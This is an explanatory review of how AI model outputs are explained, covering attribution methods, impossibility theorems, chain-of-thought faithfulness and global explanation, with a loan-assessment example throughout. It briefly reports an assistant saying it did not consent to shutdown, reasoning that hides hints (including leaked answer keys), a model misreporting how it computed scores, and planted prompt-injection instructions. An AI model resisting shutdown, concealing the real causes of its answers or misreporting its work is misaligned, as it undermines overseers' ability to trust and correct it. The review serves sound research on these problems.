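In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about right-wing conservatism by describing political trends as complex. When the prompt mentioned only conservatism, the model gave the opposite answer.

The simple version of the search hides each piece of the prompt in turn, has another model fill the gap and runs the LLM on the result. It keeps the edit with the best score, then repeats this on the remaining pieces. A prompt of 20 pieces can take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs. The main version sets a fixed limit on runs and divides them between new edits to the original prompt and further edits to promising edited prompts.

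On 500 prompts about moral questions, the main version found a contradictory response 58–71% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 66–79% for the 70-billion-parameter model, depending on the size of the pieces. The edits amounted to 19–32% of the words in the prompt, a large share for an explanation that should isolate what mattered. These success rates are lower than those for classifiers. Luss and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of explaining LLMs, but also note that many classifier methods can use gradients to choose which words to edit. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in access to the model rather than from the fact that LLMs generate text.

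CELL did much better than Llama-3.1-8B did when asked to edit the prompt. A separate classifier found contradictions in 75–85% of the responses to CELL's prompts and 12–15% of those to Llama's. The comparison gives CELL an advantage, because it makes many attempts and uses a similar classifier to choose among them. Some of the contradictions may also be due to chance, since CELL's rate rose from 75% at the lowest temperature to 85% at a higher one, where sampling is more random.

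### Comparisons of attribution methods

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares three explanation methods on DistilBERT, a small model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the real sentence and adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along the way. It usually highlighted words such as "wonderful" and gave stable results. SHAP's results were noisier and changed with the set-up. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across the network's layers, was the fastest but often highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens.

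Despite its title, the study tested only classification, and it compared the methods by inspection and did not score them. It treated an explanation as faithful if the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which again is closer to a test of plausibility. If a classifier relied on punctuation, a faithful explanation would highlight the punctuation and so look like the worst one under this criterion.

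Tests on generated text also have problems. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses seven prompts and eight small LLMs. When sampling is on, the researchers run each prompt 500 times and explain the most frequent response. This works for short answers, but 500 runs of a loan assessment would probably produce 500 different texts, leaving no most frequent response to explain.

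*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls the evaluation of attribution methods "inherently ill-posed", because nobody has a record of the true internal causes to check the results against. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider it easy in principle, because removing a passage that led to a statement should make the statement much less likely. Their test is valid for claims about the effect of removing a passage, but it doesn't show how the network used the passage. That requires tracing the computation inside the network.

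### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of baseline cases.
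- It is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The range of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as it is for ordinary neural networks.
- The feature can take many values around the case in question, and some baseline cases lie outside that neighbourhood.

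SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose a network uses only income and gives an applicant who earns 50 thousand a 0.5 probability of approval, while the average over the baseline cases is 0.3. By completeness, income must get an attribution of +0.2. But the probability could be rising or falling around 50 thousand, because the network's outputs at other incomes can be whatever makes the average 0.3. The proof generalizes this to show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both.

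Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a higher income would help or hurt. Let the specificity be the lowest chance, among all models where it would help, that their rule gives the correct answer. Let the sensitivity be the same for all models where it would hurt. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss, which is right half the time in both cases, already reaches that limit.

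This result describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and explained 20 examples per network. They tested whether the explanations could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, to which the theorem doesn't apply, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

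Attribution is still useful in some cases. Most methods give the right answer for a linear model, such as the loan formula on the log-odds scale. The gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and looking at the output. They calculate that if the output can't change faster than the input, n random trials detect sensitivity to a single feature with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the size of the change to the feature and ε is the smallest effect that matters. For a 5% change in the feature and a 1% effect, five trials detect sensitivity with at least 92% probability. With ten features that may act together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 trials.

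The theorem doesn't directly cover removing sentences from a prompt, because a sentence is either present or absent. Shapley values can still mislead in that case, as the example with two features showed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. Faithful rankings of the features must then differ between these models, so no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and the same for every good model. A lender that retrains its model could therefore give the next applicant different reasons for a decision, even if the data and accuracy had hardly changed.

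### Which passage did the answer rely on?

The best defence of attribution is that it can answer narrow, testable questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to make a model give a bad response, as an attacker might on a web page. When an attack worked, their attribution method, ContextCite, ranked the planted text as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. The correct answer is known in this test, but the planted text probably affects the output much more than most passages do. A refusal that depends a little on each of ten facts would be harder to explain.

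In another test, Llama-3-8B had to judge whether its own answers to 2,000 questions were correct. It did substantially better with only the passages that ContextCite ranked highest than with all the text. Restricting the model to the most relevant passages also improved its answers.

Attribution here identifies the text that led the model to make a statement, whereas an ordinary citation points to a source that supports it. If an assessment mentions two missed payments because the model misread a line about two late fees, no passage supports the claim, but ContextCite could still identify the misread line. If no passage has much effect on the claim, the number may have come from the training data or an unlikely draw during sampling.

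### Tracing an output to the training data

A lender can find out how one past application affected the loan formula by leaving it out and fitting the formula again. Retraining a large LLM without one document would be far too expensive. Influence functions, an older statistical technique, estimate the effect without retraining. If f is the log probability of a response, the effect of giving a training text z slightly more weight is approximately proportional to

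−∇f × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on z. Each ∇ is a gradient, which lists how sensitive a quantity is to each parameter. H describes the curvature of the training loss as the parameters change together. For a model with billions of parameters, H is much too large to compute in full.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated H well enough to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. In one response they examined, an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise unrelated. For the largest model, the most influential texts included a science fiction scene in which a computer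 named Hal asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

This suggests that larger models draw on more abstract similarities, which makes their outputs harder to explain by pointing to a source, especially since the influence was usually spread over many texts. The calculations were limited to part of the network and a fraction of the training data. They also used the model as it was before post-training, although the response came from a post-trained assistant. Earlier work had also found that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the results of retraining.

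*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, then looks for training examples that one copy predicts better than the other. It reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. Retraining is the right test, but it is practical only for small models. It is less clear how well the many attribution methods agree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of them and argues that earlier comparisons depended heavily on the choice of test.

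A simpler method is to search the training data for the words of the response. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is all public. The system finds the longest passages of a response that appear word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It keeps those with the rarest words and shows up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.5 seconds per response. An LLM judge gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

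Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the output or supports it. The search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. OLMoTrace would also do little to explain the two missed payments in the loan assessment. The phrase is so common that the filter for rare words would probably discard it, and if it didn't, the ten documents would be picked at random from a very large number.

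## A model's own account of its reasons

Users can ask an LLM why it produced an output, which they can't do with the loan formula. The reasons a language model states in words for its own output are called a self-explanation. Getting one takes about one extra reply, while methods that alter the prompt may need dozens or hundreds of runs.

If the LLM recommends refusal and only then cites the debt ratio, the sentence about the debt ratio can't have caused the recommendation. If it writes out its reasoning first (chain of thought), the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can help cause it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning, and as unfaithful when the prompt can also affect the answer directly. Unfaithful reasoning may look convincing without having produced the answer.

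### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that self-explanations are not really explanations. When a user asks a model for the reasons behind an output, the model runs the same process again, predicting tokens that suit the request, rather than inspecting the first run. If the model can't draw on facts about that run, such as the network's internal activity, its reply can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt doesn't help, because the model still writes the reasons by predicting tokens. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to explain.

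Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal databases. The lawyers were asking for confirmation rather than reasons, but the model's second reply had no more authority than its first.

A typical LLM writes its reasons in another run, but much of the internal activity that produced its answer is still available in that run. To write each new token, the model can draw on its internal activity from all the earlier text, including the prompt and its own answer. The random draws are not available, except through the tokens they selected. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses the earlier activity when it writes its reasons.

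Sarkar also counts LIME and SHAP as true explanations because they have a concrete relation to the model's behaviour. But both can work by running the model on altered inputs, without looking inside it. So an accurate account of what drives an output doesn't require seeing the mechanism. Either the model or an outsider could give such an account from having learned how the model tends to behave.

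### Reports of internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written, since anyone could read that text. Finally, the model must have registered the state internally before putting it into words.

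Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice changes to their internal activity. In one example, he recorded the activity that text in capital letters produced and subtracted the activity for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 began its reply by reporting one related to loudness or shouting, before the change could have shown up in its own text. The two best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings.

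Another experiment is more directly relevant to Sarkar's argument. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the network's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on earlier internal activity as well as the visible text. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that the models may have made up other details in their reports.

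Researchers dispute the interpretation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to their input, and suspect that the models detect anything unusual, whatever its source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' internal activity while keeping the visible text fixed, and found that their reports depended on the change.

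Detecting an injected concept is also much easier for a model than identifying why it recommended refusing a loan. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) accepts an LLM's correct inference of its own temperature setting as a minimal case of introspection, but not its description of how it wrote a creative text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states. In one study it covers, models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey adds that people can also be wrong about their own reasons. In experiments from 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

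### Planting a hint

Researchers can test stated reasons without settling whether models introspect. The usual test works as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

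Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed answers to authority figures or gave worked examples in which the correct answer's position followed a pattern. These features systematically affected the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

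Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. Young measured the rates both by using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint and by searching for keywords, with unclear cases sent to three other LLMs.

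| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then three LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears as the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint is the professor's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 points. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then gives other grounds for the answer. The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's more explicit hints, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general.

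By keyword matching, final answers mentioned the hints about 29% of the time, compared with 88% for the reasoning. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one option, which gave them little reason to discuss hints in the answer. Either way, someone who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

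Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter standard, checking whether a model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preferences. They gave 15 open models information about those preferences, such as political views. Every model stated such a decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Reasoning may therefore be less informative when an LLM retrieves an applicant's documents itself.

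### Reasons for refusing a loan

The same test works on ordinary details, which are less artificial than planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions. An LLM proposed details that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of them. The researchers then looked for details that changed the decisions but that the models cited in their reasoning for at most 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differed.

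The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. Adding a sentence about membership of a minority religion instead of a majority one raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Both explanations were plausible, but neither mentioned the only difference between the applications. Gender also affected loan decisions in five of the seven models, and their reasons usually didn't mention it.

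The 12.4% probably makes the reasoning look somewhat worse than it was, because the researchers ran each version only once. Some decisions may have changed by chance, and in those cases there was no influence of religion to report. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the general point that tests of faithfulness should allow for answers and explanations that vary between runs. But chance doesn't explain the overall shift in approvals, which was highly statistically significant.

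### When the answer needs the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning, which leaves out a cause, for unfaithful reasoning, which gives a false one. In three small models, they found that at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test. When they replaced the reasoning that failed with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that a hint can act through reasoning that doesn't name it.

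Zaman and Srivastava also sampled more chains of thought. With 16 samples per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more samples made little difference. A loan applicant normally receives only one explanation, which may be much less likely than 90% to mention the hint. If each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

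A better reason for optimism is that some tasks are too hard to do without writing out the steps. An LLM that can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass has to write down intermediate results, and a mistake in one will usually change the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. But it also cites evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

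In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence by adding mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrasing it. They found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger, more capable models, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). That paper describes newer research linking the dependence to problem difficulty and training for reasoning, rather than to model size. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on task difficulty.

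As Arcuschin and colleagues point out, a model may need its chain of thought to solve a task and still use information that the chain leaves out. In any case, a loan recommendation is a poor candidate for faithful reasoning, because a model can probably reach a yes-or-no judgement from three figures without writing anything down, and a refusal can have many respectable justifications.

### A comparison with post-hoc methods

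*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani et al., 2026) compares self-explanations with post-hoc methods on entity resolution, a task with simple answers. The model decides whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. The researchers tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ten datasets, three of which they generated so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

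Each model gave a yes-or-no answer, a score for how much each feature contributed to it, and a counterfactual, which was an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. A feature was either a whole field, such as the price, or a single word. The researchers used three prompts: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples.

They measured stability by comparing the feature rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. They had set the temperature to zero, so random sampling was not the main reason for the disagreement. Rankings of whole fields also had little relation to rankings based on the scores for the words in those fields.

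To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the top 10% of features in a model's ranking, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. After each removal, they measured the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score indicates a more faithful ranking, because removing the features that matter should lower performance quickly. For counterfactuals, they applied the suggested edit and checked whether the answer changed.

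The post-hoc methods were LEMON, a version of LIME for pairs of records; CERTA, which copies values from other records until the answer changes; and MINUN, which searches for the shortest edits that change the answer.

| | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness score, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
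| Counterfactuals that changed the answer, whole fields | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The comparison favours the post-hoc methods because they can test many edits on the model before giving an explanation, while the self-explaining model has to predict an edit's effect without testing it. CERTA's counterfactuals always changed the answer, as expected of a method that searches for such changes. But users would also receive self-explanations that haven't been tested, so the gap matters in practice.

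The researchers then asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME and gave its formulas, although several of its replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods for different records. Claude described a rule of thumb resembling LIME and said that it had not run the full algorithm. None of the three had run a formal attribution method, so ChatGPT-5's account of how it had calculated its scores was unfaithful.

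Post-hoc methods need far more computation because each edit requires another run. The researchers' hybrid method, Ellmer, collects self-explanations from all three prompts, keeps the features that most often rank near the top, and tests only those with a post-hoc method. Its faithfulness score differed from CERTA's by 0.01 on average, and its counterfactuals were equally valid. Ellmer reduces computation by up to a factor of ten according to the paper's abstract, but by a factor of ten to a hundred according to its results section. Narrowing the search can reduce computation this much because, as with Shapley values, each feature left out halves the number of possible combinations.

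Ellmer can only be as thorough as its starting list. If self-explanations rarely mention an applicant's religion, Ellmer will probably not test religion. It is better suited to checking the reasons a model gives than to finding reasons the model leaves out.

### Useful but incomplete

An explanation can be incomplete and still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other LLMs predict a model's answer to a new case that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age. The predictors saw the original answer, either with or without the model's explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

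gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

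Models' own explanations achieved gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. However, the other models hadn't studied how the first model behaved. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) worked with two small models. They used the same data about one model to train both models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change that model's behaviour. The other model predicted this as well as the model itself did. A self-explanation may therefore contain real information about how the model tends to behave, but an outsider could also learn this by observation.

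Training can make these predictions more accurate, but training a model to give good reasons is harder. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. They recommend checking explanations by experiment. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30, which strongly suggests that the names had misled the model.

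Other uses don't require faithfulness. Sarkar thinks that a model's stated reasons can help people evaluate an output, as long as the software doesn't present them as an account of how the model produced it. When an LLM writes a spreadsheet formula, users mostly need to know what the formula does. *From Plausible to Actionable* also argues for judging self-explanations by their usefulness. A loan officer who reads in an LLM's explanation that the debt ratio is too high can check the ratio against the file and the lender's policy, then decide whether it justifies a refusal. This check works just as well if the ratio had no effect on the LLM's recommendation.

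## Explaining a whole model

A loan officer can check the reasons for one recommendation, but a lender deciding whether to use a model needs to know how it treats applicants in general. The loan formula's coefficients describe this completely. Nobody can learn it by reading through a model with thousands of decision trees, so the lender has to work it out from the model's predictions for many applicants.

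### Global methods for supervised models

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on one input. The lender takes the 1,000 test applications, shuffles the debt ratios so that each applicant gets someone else's, and runs the model again. If accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, while shuffling missed payments lowers it only to 88%, the model relies more on the debt ratio. The result doesn't show whether a higher ratio helps or hurts an applicant. It can also understate the importance of overlapping inputs. If a model relies partly on the debt ratio and partly on total debt, shuffling either one leaves the other intact, so accuracy may hardly fall.

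A partial dependence curve includes the direction of the effect. The lender sets every applicant's income to 30 thousand, leaves the other details alone and averages the predicted probabilities, then does the same for 40 thousand, 50 thousand and so on. At an income of v, the height of the curve is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, applicant i's other inputs)

Some of the resulting applicants couldn't exist, such as someone who earns 30 thousand a year and repays 60 thousand of debt. The model's predictions for them may be meaningless, but they still count towards the average.

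Accumulated local effects avoid most of these cases by making only small changes. The lender takes only the applicants who earn between 40 and 50 thousand and averages how much their predictions change when income moves from the bottom of that range to the top. It does the same for every other range, and the curve is the running total of these averages. If they are 0.02 for the range from 30 to 40 thousand, 0.08 for the next range and 0.05 for the one after, the curve rises by 0.15 between 30 and 60 thousand.

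The lender can also train a small decision tree to copy the model's decisions, then read the tree. This surrogate might refuse anyone with more than two missed payments or a debt ratio above 0.5. If it matches the model for 93% of applicants, Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to the other 7%. These may be the unusual applicants for whom the lender most needs an explanation.

All of these methods can work on an LLM that does one fixed task and gives a scorable answer. The lender could swap the debt ratios in 400 loan files and count how many recommendations change. Arcuschin and colleagues used a similar measure, averaged over pairs of synthetic loan applications, and found that religion had a 3.7-point effect. But the methods need all the cases to share a list of inputs, and open-ended prompts don't.

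### Effects that cancel out

Another way to get a global explanation is to average many local ones, but this can hide what a model does. Suppose that three models differ in how a longer repayment period affects the probability of approval:

| | First 500 applicants | Other 500 applicants | Average effect | Average size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Model B | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
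| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repayment period affects every applicant's result in model A, yet its average effect is zero, as it is in model C, which ignores the repayment period. A partial dependence curve for model A could be flat. Many summaries of SHAP values average the sizes of the effects without their signs, which distinguishes model A from model C but not from model B.

Splitting the applicants into the right groups would solve the problem. Perhaps the first 500 have steady jobs and the others don't. But the lender has to know which groups to try. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, 190 pairs of facts and 1,140 sets of three could define the groups. For an LLM, the relevant difference could be almost anything in the prompt. The effect of religion on loan approvals was also a net figure, so some decisions may have changed in the opposite direction.

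### When is a global explanation easier to compute?

A global explanation covers more cases than a local one, so it might seem harder to find. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that this depends on the type of model. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and explanations that list the inputs sufficient to settle a decision. A set of inputs S is locally sufficient for an applicant x if the decision stays the same whatever values z the other inputs take:

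f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z

The set is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible applicant. The task is to find the smallest such set.

Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady income, 5 for no missed payments and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with a steady income and no missed payments, but no home, has two equally short local explanations, since either fact guarantees approval. The smallest global explanation is income and payment history together. Home ownership never matters, because its 1 point could only change the decision for someone with exactly 4 points from the other two facts, which is impossible. If the lender raised the cutoff to 6, home ownership would decide the outcome for anyone with exactly 5 points from the other two.

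For linear models like this one, the local task is easy. The lender lists the applicant's facts in order of how strongly they support the decision, and stops when the remaining facts could no longer reverse it. The global task is harder because it requires checking whether any combination of the other facts falls just short of the cutoff. With 50 other facts, there are about a quadrillion combinations. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global task is coNP-complete, which means that no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This result describes the worst case, and the check is fast if all the points are small whole numbers, because few different totals are then possible.

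For decision trees, the global task is easy but the local one is hard. We can find out whether an input ever matters by comparing pairs of branches that end in different decisions. But a short explanation for a refused applicant has to use a few of the applicant's facts to rule out every branch that ends in approval. Different facts may rule out different branches, and finding the smallest set that rules out all of them is NP-complete. For neural networks, the local task is also harder than the global one, although neither is easy. Even deciding whether a network gives the same answer to every input can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle.

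Bassan and colleagues also prove an exact relationship between local and global explanations. Suppose the lender knew, for every possible applicant, all the combinations of inputs whose change could reverse the decision. The smallest set containing at least one input from each combination would be the smallest global explanation. So local explanations determine the global one, but only if the lender has all of them and doesn't average them.

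The definition of sufficiency is too strict to be useful for an LLM. If the rest of a prompt can be anything, it can include an instruction to reverse the recommendation, so hardly any part of the prompt is sufficient. The results are more useful as evidence against ranking models on a single scale of interpretability. A linear model can be easy to explain for one applicant and hard to explain for all of them, even though anyone can read its coefficients.

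### How short can a complete explanation be?

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies to every type of model. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of any output as precisely as required. The limit depends on two quantities:

- The log loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. It is the logarithm of perplexity without the adjustment for length, so it is low for a good model.
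- The complexity of a text, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the text when given the prompt.

If the explanation has n ASCII characters of 7 bits each, then on average

log loss + 7n + 2 log₂(7n + 1) ≥ complexity + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The reasoning behind the inequality resembles file compression:

1. The explanation gives the probability of every possible text.
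2. A standard compression method can use those probabilities to store the actual text in about as many bits as the log loss.
3. The explanation and the compressed text together form a program that prints the text, so their combined length can't be less than the complexity.

The logarithmic term accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, and the constant accounts for the length of the fixed program that interprets the explanation and decompresses the text.

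Suppose the complexity is 10,000 bits and the log loss is 4,000. If we ignore the constant, the explanation has to supply most of the remaining 6,000 bits, which takes 854 characters, or about 150 words. A shorter explanation must leave out some of the model's behaviour, unless the model predicts the text less well.

An explanation of 150 words is easy to read, so the minimum length is not very restrictive in this case. This minimum can never be much longer than the response, because a program can always print a text by containing it in full. A text with a complexity of 10,000 bits has at least about 1,400 characters. The minimum applies to explaining a model's behaviour on one prompt. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single prompt.

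Applying the same reasoning to many prompts at once gives a much stronger result. Suppose a model can correctly give the birthdays of a million people. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, and no short rule generates them, so a completely faithful explanation has to list them all as well as describe how the model looks them up. The list alone takes about 1.2 million characters.

At the other extreme, the two quantities can be almost equal. If someone asks a model for 1,000 coin tosses and it gives each side a probability of one half, the log loss is 1,000 bits and a typical sequence has about the same complexity. The limit then barely constrains the explanation, and a single sentence can describe the model's behaviour completely. Suzuki and Wang point out that the two quantities are not close in general, but a large complexity alone doesn't imply a long explanation.

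Nobody can calculate the limit for a real model, because no program can compute the complexity of every text. The constant is also unknown, and if it were −6,000 bits, the requirement in the invented case would disappear. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that real text is complex in the relevant sense, since programs wrote it poorly before large models existed.

The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations. It sets no minimum length for an explanation that is right about 99% of a model's behaviour, or about all of its behaviour concerning loans. A model's own parameters are a completely faithful explanation, but a small LLM may have 7 billion of them, which is 56 billion bits at 8 bits each. Reading them without stopping would take about 14 years at the human reading speed Suzuki and Wang estimate. They conclude that researchers should aim to explain the parts of a model's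 behaviour that matter for its use, and that rules for AI should assume that explanations are incomplete.

### Superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by breaking it into parts that people can understand and working out how they interact. The neuron, which produces a single number called its activation, is the obvious part to start with, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

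Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Missed payments | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network can detect whether the text is about debt by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in the debt row and adding the results. This gives 1 if only debt is present and −0.5 if only one of the other concepts is, and the network can ignore negative values. If debt and missed payments are both present, the two activations are −1 and 0, and the calculation for each concept gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it responds to all three concepts and might conclude that it has no clear meaning.

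### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

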